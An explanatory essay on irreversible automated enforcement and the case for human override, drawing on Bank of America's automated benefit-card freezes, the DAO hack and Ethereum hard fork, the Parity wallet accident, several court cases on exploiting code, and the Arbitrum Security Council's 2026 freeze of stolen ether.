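# Irreversible automated enforcement and the need for human override in AI governance

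## How a rule comes to enforce itself

Automated enforcement means applying a rule to a case and carrying out the consequence without a person deciding that case. A program on a blockchain pays out a deposit once set conditions are met. A social media company's software scores a message as abusive and deletes the account that posted it. A benefits agency's computer compares two sets of income records and sends somebody a demand for repayment. People wrote these rules and own the machines, but nobody looked at the affected person's case before the consequence took effect.

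Organisations automate enforcement because they have more cases than staff, and because some cases, such as a thief emptying an account, are over in minutes. Software also treats identical inputs identically, which tired officials may not. But a mistake in the rule affects everyone who meets its criteria, often before anybody has noticed. How much harm this does depends on whether a person or body has the power to override the system, meaning to stop, change or undo its decisions, and whether the effects can still be reversed by the time they use it.

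### Six steps and one bank account

Any act of enforcement, with or without a computer, has six steps. Somebody writes the rule, and a person or machine detects a case that may fall under it. The next two steps are deciding whether the rule applies and carrying out the consequence. The fifth is review, a second look at the decision. The sixth is repair, which returns a wrongly penalised person to their earlier position as far as possible.

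Suppose a bank's written policy is to block accounts that fraudsters have taken over. A clerk notices cash withdrawals in a city where the customer does not live, and rings her. If she answers and says she is on holiday, the matter ends there. If she doesn't answer, the clerk may block the account overnight, take her angry call in the morning, lift the block and refund the fee for a payment that bounced. The clerk has then carried out all six steps and done a good deal of work that the policy never mentioned, such as ringing to find out whether the customer was on holiday.

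In 2020 Bank of America removed human reviewers from its handling of disputed withdrawals on prepaid debit cards, which it used to pay out unemployment benefits for 12 states. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated, and its *Consent Order* (2022) describes what happened, though the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. If a cardholder reported a withdrawal she had not made, the law required the bank to investigate. Until late September 2020, its staff could compare the location of the withdrawal with her home, pull the cash machine's camera footage, or call her.

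Then the pandemic brought a surge of reports. Some came from criminals who filed false claims to extract more money, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. In response, the bank began using an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators on 28 September. If a report matched any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and froze the account. A person who had reported a theft could therefore lose both the claim and access to any money left in the account. Frozen accounts also could not receive new benefit payments.

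The trouble began when the bank wrote the rule. In an internal presentation that September, it conceded that findings of fraud would need "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". It used the three indicators instead. The bank also applied the filter retroactively to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. For about two months in the autumn, the freezes did not take effect as the bank intended. When it found the fault, it froze most of the flagged accounts at once, around 17 December.

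Frozen accounts received almost no review. Denial letters to Californians did not mention that the bank had frozen the account. To regain access, cardholders generally had to prove their identity again through the state's unemployment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. The bank made an exception for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

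In March 2021 the bank changed how flagged cardholders regained access, but not how the filter judged their claims. It began to block cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could get a blocked card working again by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The filter kept rejecting claims until June, by which time it had flagged reports from over 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB found that tens of thousands of the rejections in California alone were wrong. In December 2023 the agency alleged that a second bank, based in Minneapolis, had widened its freeze criteria in the same summer and wrongly frozen the accounts of "tens of thousands" of benefit recipients, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*.

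### "Code is law"

Lawrence Lessig argued in *On liberty in cyberspace* that the internet's software and hardware regulate behaviour much as statutes do. Harvard Magazine published the essay in January 2000 under the title "Code Is Law". Lessig's first example is the internet's basic protocols, which move data between networks without identifying the sender or the content. This protects speech and makes policing harder, whatever legislatures think. His other example is proof of age. Someone who uses a driver's licence to prove they are over 18 also reveals their name and address. A digital certificate could reveal only their age, or it could reveal everything, so its designer determines how much privacy users have.

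Lessig drew a political conclusion from this observation about power. "People choose how the code does these things," he wrote, and since code can change, he argued that citizens should examine it as they would an act of Congress and hold it to constitutional values.

In blockchain circles, people came to use the same three words in a stronger sense, to mean that whatever the code permits is the final outcome. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, adding entries under shared rules, so that no single operator can alter a past entry. A private key is a long secret number that authorises transfers from an address on the ledger. Whoever has the key can move the assets at that address, and no one can issue a replacement key. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met.

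A smart contract might hold a tenant's deposit and pay it to the landlord unless the tenant sends a confirmation by midnight on Friday. If the tenant spends Friday in hospital and doesn't send it, the landlord gets the money. A judge would want to hear about the hospital stay, but the program has no input for it. In *Code-Driven Law*, Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) writes that such code will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Ordinary law separates these steps. A legislature enacts a text, officials apply it, and a court makes the final decision on what it means, helped by deliberately loose terms such as "good faith". A programmer has to replace such terms with exact conditions beforehand, and so has to decide how the code will treat situations nobody has yet imagined.

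How much of a rulebook can be written as code is disputed. UK financial regulators have experimented with turning their rules into executable code, partly because they believed this would remove the need for human interpretation. Georgosouli (2023) argues in *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* that only part of the rules' content can be translated into code and that human interpretation should remain.

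Still, the strong reading has some merit. Two strangers who trust neither each other nor each other's courts get an outcome that no insider can change, under a rule that both could have inspected. The weakness is that they may still misunderstand the program they accept. Hildebrandt points out that it is then an open question whether the code is the agreement or only evidence of one. A whole network had to face that question after the 2016 raid on The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts. Lessig's essay does not support the strong reading. He treated code as something that people make and ought to answer for, and in his view an outcome is not right just because a program produced it.

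### Recorded facts and estimated facts

The tenant's program could at least determine with certainty whether a confirmation had reached the ledger by midnight. Most enforcement outside blockchains lacks this certainty, because no record establishes that a person is a fraudster.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually by computing a score from patterns in past examples. The decision threshold is the score at which the organisation acts. A false positive is a case the system wrongly treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation it misses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

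Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If the bank raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 0.1% of honest customers and catches 60% of the frauds, it still flags 999 honest accounts and 600 fraudulent ones, and the number of missed frauds rises from 100 to 400. Because fraud is so rare, even a small error rate among honest customers can produce more false flags than true ones. If a clerk reviews each flag, the errors cost the bank some wages, but if a flag freezes the account, honest customers lose access to their money.

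A smart contract applies an exact rule to recorded facts, while an AI system estimates the facts and often interprets the rule too. This difference determines how far evidence from one field applies to the other. India's new rules on suspect bank accounts illustrate both estimation and interpretation. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) quotes the definition of a "money mule account" as one used on another person's behalf, "knowingly or unknowingly", to receive or pass on the proceeds of crime. Software that looks for such accounts has to guess where the money came from and decide in practice what "highly suspicious" means.

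Blockchain failures are therefore good evidence about badly written rules and about execution that leaves no room for judgement, but they are almost no evidence of how often an AI system will misjudge a person. That evidence has to come from content moderation and public administration, where bad estimates as well as bad rules lead to wrongful account bans and mistaken debts. The two kinds of failure can overlap. Bank of America's filter was a short list of fixed flags, as exact as any smart contract, but the flags stood in for a fact the bank had stopped checking. A smart contract can also take a classifier's output as its input, as in Hildebrandt's example of car insurance that raises the premium when the car detects a certain level of driver fatigue. She expects such hybrids to go wrong more often, because nobody can train a model on future data.

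A language model has one advantage over fixed code like the deposit program: it can take the tenant's hospital letter into account if it receives it. However, nobody can know in advance what the model will conclude.

### What "irreversible" can mean

People use the word for at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a system has no way to undo an action. If a person sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address, only the holder of that address's private key can send it back, and there may be no such holder. The network's participants could agree to change the rules and reverse the transfer, but those who refuse can keep using the old rules, which splits the network (a hard fork). Similarly, a company that has erased an account's data, including backups, cannot restore it. Both are final dispositions, which settle a case permanently. A freeze, by contrast, holds an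 asset or account without deciding who is entitled to it, and somebody can always lift it.

Sometimes an action can be undone, but nobody can get it undone in time. A single command could have restored any account that Bank of America froze, but cardholders had to go through a state agency with about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week. Such delays don't depend on whether a person or a program closed the account. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who says that Bank of America closed his business account with about $50,000 inside. Eighteen months later, he was suing to get the money back.

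Reversing a decision does not always undo the harm it caused. Some of the cardholders whose accounts the bank froze ran up late fees, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. The CFPB recognised this when it ordered the bank to repay the money it had wrongly denied and to add a lump sum for the financial harm people suffered while they were locked out. It ordered this compensation in July 2022, more than a year after the bank had switched the filter off. A proper measure of reversibility includes these losses, so a freeze can be much less reversible than it looks.

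### Before, during, after

A person can intervene in the process at three points. At a human checkpoint, the system cannot proceed until somebody approves. A power to stop lets somebody halt an action under way. In an appeal, the person affected starts a review of a decision already made.

When an action cannot be undone, an appeal comes too late to recover anything, so human override depends on approving the action beforehand or stopping it partway. Stopping it works only if the action takes some time and someone is watching. Approval works even for instant actions, but it delays every case, including those where a theft is under way. An appeal requires no work until someone brings it, but people have to know what happened to them, and many of the Californians did not.

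The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, recently combined two of the three in one procedure, under an order from the Supreme Court. Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) gives the final terms, which bind banks from 1 July 2027. Software may flag an account, but someone at "an appropriately higher level" must approve a hold on withdrawals, and the RBI tells banks to avoid "mechanical application" of holds to whole accounts. The bank must promptly give the customer its reasons and a named contact. The customer has seven days to explain, and the bank then has seven more to decide. If the bank keeps the hold, it must report the case to the police. If no authority orders the hold to continue within 30 days, the bank must lift it on the 31st day.

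The RBI has separately proposed a "Stop Switch" that would let customers instantly block further payments from their own accounts, according to the Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026). It would protect customers from fraudsters, not from the bank, and like most stop mechanisms it would not recover money that has already left the account.

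The Indian procedure's release on day 31 puts the burden of acting on whoever wants the penalty to continue. However, the bank has to lift the hold only if it is satisfied with its own further checks on the account. Even when everyone meets the deadlines, an innocent customer whose explanation fails to convince the bank could wait about six weeks, long enough to miss a rent payment. Gupta (2026) notes in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* that the September draft was slower still, giving the customer 20 days and the bank ten, and capping the hold at 60 days. Gupta worries about staffing, because small co-operative banks cannot run a fraud desk around the clock as large banks can, but must now judge explanations within the same seven days.

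## Smart contracts that did what they were written to do

The DAO was a fund with no fraud desk. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. Slock.it, the German start-up that created it, intended its smart contracts to replace both the fund managers and the back office. The website promised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", according to *The DAO*, Gerard's critical account of the project.

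In *The DAO hack* (2021), Junion explains that investors paid in ether and received tokens that carried votes. Any token holder could propose an investment. If a proposal passed and holders of at least 20% of the tokens had taken part, the program sent the money. Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave by calling a split function, which moved their share into a new "child DAO". The contracts went live on 30 April 2016, and after that nobody, including Slock.it, could edit them. They took in 12.7 million ether from about 11,000 investors. This was roughly a seventh of all ether in existence and was worth about $150 million at the time.

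### Paying first, updating afterwards

Suppose a much smaller fund holds 100 coins, and its ledger credits 10 to one investor and 90 to everybody else. To handle a withdrawal, the program looks up the investor's balance, sends that many coins, and then sets the balance to zero. The flaw is the order of the last two steps. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a smart contract, and the payment can trigger that contract's code before the sender's program reaches its next line. An attacker can therefore write a recipient contract that responds to each payment by requesting another withdrawal while the ledger still shows a balance of 10.

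| Request | Balance on the ledger | Paid out | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

After the fifth payment, the attacker's contract stops requesting withdrawals. The program then finishes processing all five requests, setting the attacker's balance to zero each time. The ledger now shows nothing owed to the attacker and 90 coins owed to the other investors, but the fund holds only 50. Every instruction ran as the programmers had written it. If they had set the balance to zero before sending the payment, the balance would have been zero by the second request, and the attacker would have left with 10 coins.

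The DAO's attacker called the split function hundreds of times, and each call moved more ether into a child DAO that nobody else had joined.

Several people had warned of problems. Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues publicly called for a moratorium that May, as Sirer recalls in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). On 9 June another developer publicly described the repeated-withdrawal bug. Slock.it swapped the two lines in its draft of the next version and assured investors that their money was safe. The contracts that held the money kept the old order because nobody could change them.

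The attacker began draining funds on 17 June, at about $8 million an hour, and stopped after six hours. Nobody knew why. By then the attacker's child DAO held 3.6 million ether. Gerard puts the loss at $50 million and Sirer at about $60 million. The dollar figure depends on when the ether is valued, because news of the theft lowered its price from about $20 to $15.

With no emergency stop available, a group of developers planned to use the same bug to drain the fund before the attacker could finish, then return the money. One of them, Alex Van de Sande, was ready to start from his flat in Rio de Janeiro, but his internet connection failed half an hour before the window closed. Four days later, copycats began draining what was left. The rescuers, who called themselves Robin Hood, were faster this time and secured 7.2 million ether in a child DAO of their own.

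### Forty-one days

The attacker could not spend the stolen ether for 41 days. A new child DAO could not consider any proposal for the first 27 days, and a proposal to pay money out then needed two weeks of voting. Throughout the 41 days, anyone could see the ether on the public ledger.

The developers first planned to freeze the attacker's child DAO with a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that older software still accepts. The miners, who ran the computers that added entries to the ledger, would have refused every transaction that touched it. The developers dropped the plan after three researchers, Sirer among them, found in late June that it would let anybody jam the network. Miners charge a fee for running a program, but the only general way to learn whether a program will touch the child DAO is to run it. A miner who then refused the transaction would collect nothing for the work.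 An attacker could therefore flood the network, without paying anything, with long computations that touched the child DAO in their last step.

The remaining option was a hard fork. Ether holders voted on it through a website, with one vote per ether, and 87% of the votes were in favour. Turnout was only about 5.5%, or roughly 4.5 million of the 82 million ether then in existence. The vote was not binding, and everyone who ran an Ethereum computer still had to choose which software to install. Most miners installed the new version. On 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000, it moved all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract, where investors could collect what they had paid in.

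The fork added a single exception to the rules, aimed at a short list of contracts. It left past entries in place, including everyone else's transactions since June. *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) calls it a full rollback that took about 12 million ether from the hackers' accounts, but the attacker held 3.6 million, and 12 million is close to everything the fund had owned.

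Such a narrow correction was possible only because the ether had stayed put. The fork took effect 33 days after the theft, with about a week to spare. If the attacker had been able to cash out on 17 June, the ether would have passed through exchanges to people who had paid for it in good faith. The network would then have had to take it from those buyers, cancel nearly five weeks of everyone's transactions, or leave the theft alone. Slock.it had included the delay so that investors could debate proposals, and it helped against theft only as a side effect. Before the launch, Sirer had worried about the slow exit because investors could not simply withdraw their funds.

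Even so, the reversal was incomplete. Some miners refused the new software and kept extending the old ledger, whose currency became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the fork now had the same amount of each currency. The attacker lost the ether but kept the Ethereum Classic, which according to Morris was worth about $7 million that September, roughly an eighth of the value originally taken. The Robin Hood group also had Ethereum Classic and sent 2.9 million of it to Poloniex, a cryptocurrency exchange, to sell for ether. Poloniex froze 86% of the money and later returned it, and the group set up a refund for investors on the old ledger too. A company that holds customers' coins can freeze them even if the ledger has no function for doing so.

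### The argument over immutability

The day after the attack, somebody posted an open letter that thanked The DAO for its "reward" and described the repeated withdrawals as an "explicitly coded feature". The writer warned that any fork would amount to seizing legitimate property and would ruin all confidence in smart contracts. The signature turned out to be invalid, so the writer may have been a prankster, but many people who had no part in the attack agreed with the reasoning. On the strong reading of "code is law", the attacker had read the contract carefully and used it as written, and the investors could have read it too.

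Other opponents, who didn't rely on the strong reading, pointed out that Ethereum itself had worked perfectly and only one badly written program on it had failed. They argued that rescuing that program's investors would give the next fund less reason to write careful code. Critics also objected to who was asking for the rescue, because several leaders of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, had served as The DAO's curators or put money into it. Gerard's summary is that code is law until the largest investors could lose money.

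Supporters replied that people should have the final say over what a ledger records, and that the attacker's conduct was wrong and most likely illegal. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, later called it "silly" to push values like immutability to such extremes. There was also a practical worry, because the attacker held about 5% of all ether, which Sirer thought was enough to destabilise the system.

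The claim that the bug was a feature is weak, since Slock.it had already written the fix when the attack began. The letter's prediction also failed. Ethereum is still the second-largest cryptocurrency, and Ethereum Classic is worth far less than 1% as much. The conflict of interest is harder to answer. Nobody outside the network had the power to approve or refuse the fork, so people with money at stake helped decide whether to make an exception for themselves. That doesn't make their decision wrong, but it does mean that the next victims could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

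### The accident at Parity

The next victims were customers of Parity Technologies, which wrote one of the main programs for running Ethereum and also offered a wallet. The wallet was a smart contract that released ether only when several key holders approved. To save on fees, each wallet contained little code of its own and used a shared library, another smart contract, for the rest. Parity had released a new version of the library in July 2017, after thieves exploited a flaw in the old one and took about 150,000 ether.

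The new library had a function for setting up a wallet and naming its owner. Parity had never run that function on the library itself, so it had no owner. On 6 November 2017 a user named devops199 ran it, became the owner, and then used another function that let an owner delete the contract. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote. The ether stayed where it was, but the code that could have spent it no longer existed, and 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million, became unusable. Parity admitted in its account of the accident that a contributor had recommended in August that it set up the library properly. The company had treated this as a convenience to add in a later update.

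In April 2018 a Parity developer submitted Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999 (EIP-999), which would use a future hard fork to put a corrected copy of the library at the old address and make the wallets work again. In some ways this was less drastic than the 2016 request. It would take nothing from anyone, since no attacker was claiming the ether and the ledger showed which wallet held what. Ether holders voted again, this time with 55% of the ether against, 39% in favour and the rest indifferent. The developers never scheduled the change, and the ether is still stuck.

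Opponents asked why the network should help these owners and not the many people who had lost ether by mistyping an address or misplacing a key. Parity had been careless twice in five months. It had also written some of the software that would have to carry out the repair, so it could ask for a favour that few others could. The largest victim was a foundation closely tied to the company. People also remembered that the last exception had split the network.

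The delay doesn't explain why The DAO's investors got their money back and Parity's customers, whose claim was less disputed, did not. Nobody could move Parity's ether, so the network could have restored it at any time, and still could. The delay made the 2016 rescue possible, but people still had to support it. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether and had thousands of investors, many of whom had a say in the decision. The Parity wallets held about half of 1%, and leaving them frozen made all other ether very slightly scarcer. The DAO's supporters could also point to a thief and a late-July deadline for recovering the money. Parity's customers had no deadline, so their opponents could prevent a rescue by doing nothing. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

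Ethereum had no small body with emergency powers, like the security councils of some later networks, so each rescue needed support from the network at large, a very demanding requirement for an override. By 2021, according to Junion, the network had not bailed out anyone else.

### Whether the code's result is the legal result

The network's participants changed their own ledger without asking a court. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, a company had similarly changed its customers' accounts without asking a court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, used the exchange through a program that one of B2C2's directors had largely written. The program normally set its prices from the other orders on the exchange. The director had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, in case there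 were too few orders to calculate from.

In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems after changing passwords, and its software stopped placing orders, which left few offers on the exchange. Quoine's platform then began closing out the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

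Under the exchange's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine relied on a later document that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the judges held that this document had never become part of the contract. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers on the other side had made a mistake that B2C2 should not profit from. This defence requires the other party to have known of the mistake, but two programs had made these trades with no person watching. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's director knew and intended when he wrote the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. Quoine had therefore broken its contract and owed damages.

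One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on first seeing the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have known something had gone badly wrong. His approach allows human judgement after the event, when a person first looks at the case. The majority's approach protects traders who need to know that a completed sale is final, but it leaves an absurd price standing if the programmer was merely careful. It also depends on the program always doing the same thing with the same inputs. The trial judge had observed that the law might have to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

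The judges upheld the code's result because Quoine had promised in ordinary language that trades were final and had kept no right to undo them. They did not treat the code as law. A properly agreed clause on abnormal prices would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades as it did.

American courts have considered in criminal cases whether using a smart contract as written can be fraud. Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO, and then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. Prosecutors said he never intended to repay. Eisenberg called it a "successful and legal trading strategy". A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

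In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, which left the government free to consider trying Eisenberg again. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false representation and he could not find one. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" button carried a duty to repay. The button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". Eisenberg also hadn't lied about what his collateral was worth, because the platform measured that automatically.

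The ruling does not go as far as the slogan. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not let Mango's design excuse what Eisenberg allegedly did to the token's price on other exchanges, and assessed that conduct by its effect on the wider market. A platform's code may therefore shape what its users can expect of each other, but it cannot set the rules for other markets.

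A second Manhattan judge has since reached a similar result. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took $25 million from three traders' bots in 12 seconds. They ran some of the computers that add blocks to Ethereum, and used them to offer the bots a bait transaction. They then sent an invalid signature to a program called MEV-Boost, which exposed the contents of the next block before it was final. This let the brothers change the bait from a purchase into a sale. Ethereum's code penalised them for the signature. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing in early 2026 at which Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether that penalty worked like a rule. The defence lawyer said it was only a "disincentive", and compared the case to Eisenberg's. Prosecutors answered that MEV-Boost's specifications described it as a safeguard against such changes, and that its makers had fixed the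 bug within 24 hours.

Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She found no misrepresentation in the transactions, and noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. She said she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke some law that prosecutors had not invoked. Such an acquittal doesn't establish that the code's result is correct, or even that the winner may keep the money, since a civil court can order repayment without finding fraud.

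A Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a Maryland man of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Prosecutors said he had exploited bugs in the exchange's software. His lawyer told the jury that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360 reported in *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, so the jury may have been deciding mainly who took the money rather than whether the code permitted it.

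The government has appealed against Eisenberg's acquittal on wire fraud. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argue that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also reject the idea that a self-executing program is a special kind of counterparty. Banks already approve loan applications by computer, they write, and nobody thinks this leaves borrowers free to deceive the banks. They add that people also controlled Mango's program and could change or pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg's trades.

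## Emergency freezes and disputes over frozen funds

Arbitrum has a small body with emergency powers, which Ethereum lacked in 2016. It is a layer-2 network, which processes transactions outside Ethereum to reduce fees and then records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it as the Arbitrum DAO, voting directly or through delegates. A twelve-member Security Council can also change the network's core contracts immediately if nine members sign. In 2026 the council twice used this power to take stolen cryptocurrency from a thief.

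### Nine signatures and one transaction

The first theft was from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents a claim on ether locked up to help secure Ethereum. People move rsETH between networks over a bridge, which locks tokens on one network and issues equivalents on the other. The bridge relied on outside verifiers to confirm what had happened on the other network, and was configured to require only one. On 18 April attackers got that verifier to confirm a fake message, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026). This gave them 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. They deposited the tokens as collateral with Aave and other lending platforms, and borrowed about $236 million in ether.

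About 30,766 ether of the proceeds, worth $71 million, went to an address on Arbitrum. Only the thief had the private key. The council got round this through the Inbox, a smart contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. According to its own account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the operation had four steps:

1. The council replaced the Inbox's code with a version that had one extra function. This function could send Arbitrum an instruction that appeared to come from somebody else's address.
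2. It used the function to impersonate the thief's address.
3. In the thief's name, it ordered a transfer of the ether to a new address, which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock.
4. It put the Inbox's original code back.

Arbitrum contributors had prepared the operation, and council members checked it before signing. The steps ran as a unit, so a failure at any point would have cancelled all of them. The network kept running and did not split. Ethereum had needed 33 days and a hard fork to do much the same thing in 2016.

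The council's post says the freeze happened at 11:26pm Eastern Time on 21 April. That date is probably wrong, because *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026) reported on the 21st that the freeze had happened on the 20th. The time zone may explain the error, since late evening on the 20th in New York is already the 21st in universal time. If the freeze was on the 20th, the council acted between two and three days after the theft. It froze about a quarter of what the attackers had taken.

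"Freeze" describes the result better than the method. The council could hold the ether only by transferring it without the key holder's authorisation. It left open who should have the ether, but it could have used the same method to send it to anyone.

### Speed and the missing criteria

Most commenters on the council's post were grateful, though several were also uneasy. One supporter wrote that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing all the money, but added that the council had published no criteria for using the power and had not disclosed whether outside authorities took part in the decision. "The absence of a framework around it is the problem," the commenter wrote, asking for a policy that defined when the council could bypass a vote and who could request it, and that required a report afterwards.

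The point about speed is right. A proposal listed by Goverland (2026) sets out the stages of a full Arbitrum vote on a change of this kind. Discussion takes a week, a non-binding preliminary vote takes another week, and the binding vote opens three days after submission and runs for 14 days. Waiting periods and confirming messages between the two networks add at least 18 more days, for a total of about 49. The DAO's attacker had to wait 41 days under the fund's own rules, and could still have withdrawn the money before such a vote took effect.

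But the need for speed does not justify the lack of criteria. The council could have written them before April, and following them would have taken little time during the emergency. Without them, even basic facts are unclear. A council member said that the group had acted after "countless hours of debates" and with input from law enforcement, according to Travers Smith. Another commenter asked whether the authorities must request a freeze before the council may carry one out, which the council's post does not make clear.

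April's theft would have met almost any sensible criteria for a freeze, since it was large and recent, and anyone could follow the money on a public ledger. Avraham Eisenberg's trades on Mango Markets would have been much harder to judge, since more than three years later the courts are still deciding whether they were fraud. If the proceeds had passed through Arbitrum, the council would have had a few hours to decide. Investigators may also trace stolen money to the wrong address. Travers Smith warns that if a governance body takes an innocent owner's assets, the owner may have a complaint against whoever received them, and possibly against the body itself.

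Commenters disagreed about how much power the council had used. One praised the freeze as an example of authority "within a narrow scope". Another, Robby Greenfield, thought the scope was effectively unlimited, because the council can rewrite core contracts and had just shown that it could impersonate any address that deals with Arbitrum through Ethereum. Greenfield is closer to the truth. The council's action was narrow because its members showed restraint, and nothing in the software would have stopped nine of them from adding a different function.

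### Rival claims on the ether

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other organisations proposed in *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) that the Arbitrum DAO release the ether to DeFi United, an industry relief effort for the theft's victims. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Backs $71M Kelp ETH Release* reports that the preliminary vote ended with 90.96% in favour, less than 1% against and nearly all the rest abstaining.

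Before that vote had closed, a lawyer named Charlie Gerstein posted a restraining notice on the forum, which his firm served on 1 May. His clients had won three terrorism judgments against North Korea in American courts between 2010 and 2016, totaling roughly $877 million before interest, and North Korea had not paid. Investigators had publicly attributed the Kelp theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The creditors therefore argued that the frozen ether was North Korean property and that they could collect it.

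Under the New York statute quoted in the notice, a person who holds property in which a debtor has an interest may not transfer it without direction from a court or sheriff. The restraint lasts up to a year, and disobeying it is contempt of court. While the thief held the key, neither these creditors nor KelpDAO had a realistic chance of getting the ether, but the council's rescue also put it within reach of a court.

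Aave's American company, Aave LLC, filed an emergency motion on 4 May. According to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*, the company argued that a thief does not become the owner of what he steals, so property recovered from him still belongs to the victim. It also argued that the creditors' evidence of North Korean responsibility consisted of "internet-post hearsay opinions". If the judge kept the restraint in place, Aave wanted the creditors to post a cash bond of at least $300 million to cover the damage.

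The first argument is strong, but it does not fit the facts perfectly. Lending platforms lent the attackers this ether under the platforms' own rules, against collateral that turned out to be worthless, so the attackers did not take it from anyone's wallet. The common law has long distinguished goods that a thief takes from goods that an owner hands over because of a deception. In the second case, the deceiver does get title, though the owner can cancel it. The principle that "a thief owns nothing" therefore does not settle the dispute, although a court might well reach the same result under either rule.

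The delegates had to vote on whether to move property that a legal notice told them not to move. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* warned that delegates risked unlimited personal liability if they moved it before a ruling. One delegate abstained from the preliminary vote for that reason. Others asked for the indemnities that the proposal already offered to the Arbitrum Foundation and the council.

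yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that on 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett let the DAO vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and protected everyone who took part. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, and Aave LLC agreed to obey the notice as if the creditors had served it on the company directly. The judge left every other question for later. The sponsors then amended their proposal, replacing the original recipient, a wallet that needed signatures from three of four organisations, with one controlled by Aave LLC alone.

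One participant objected that Aave LLC was "a much easier entity to control and sue". That is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep the ether out of court, but it helps a judge who needs somebody to carry out her decision. The governance team of L2BEAT, which analyses layer-2 networks, voted in favour and wrote that the court had not compelled the DAO to do anything. The order did permit a transfer without requiring one, but with the notice in force, the only other safe choice was to leave the ether where it was.

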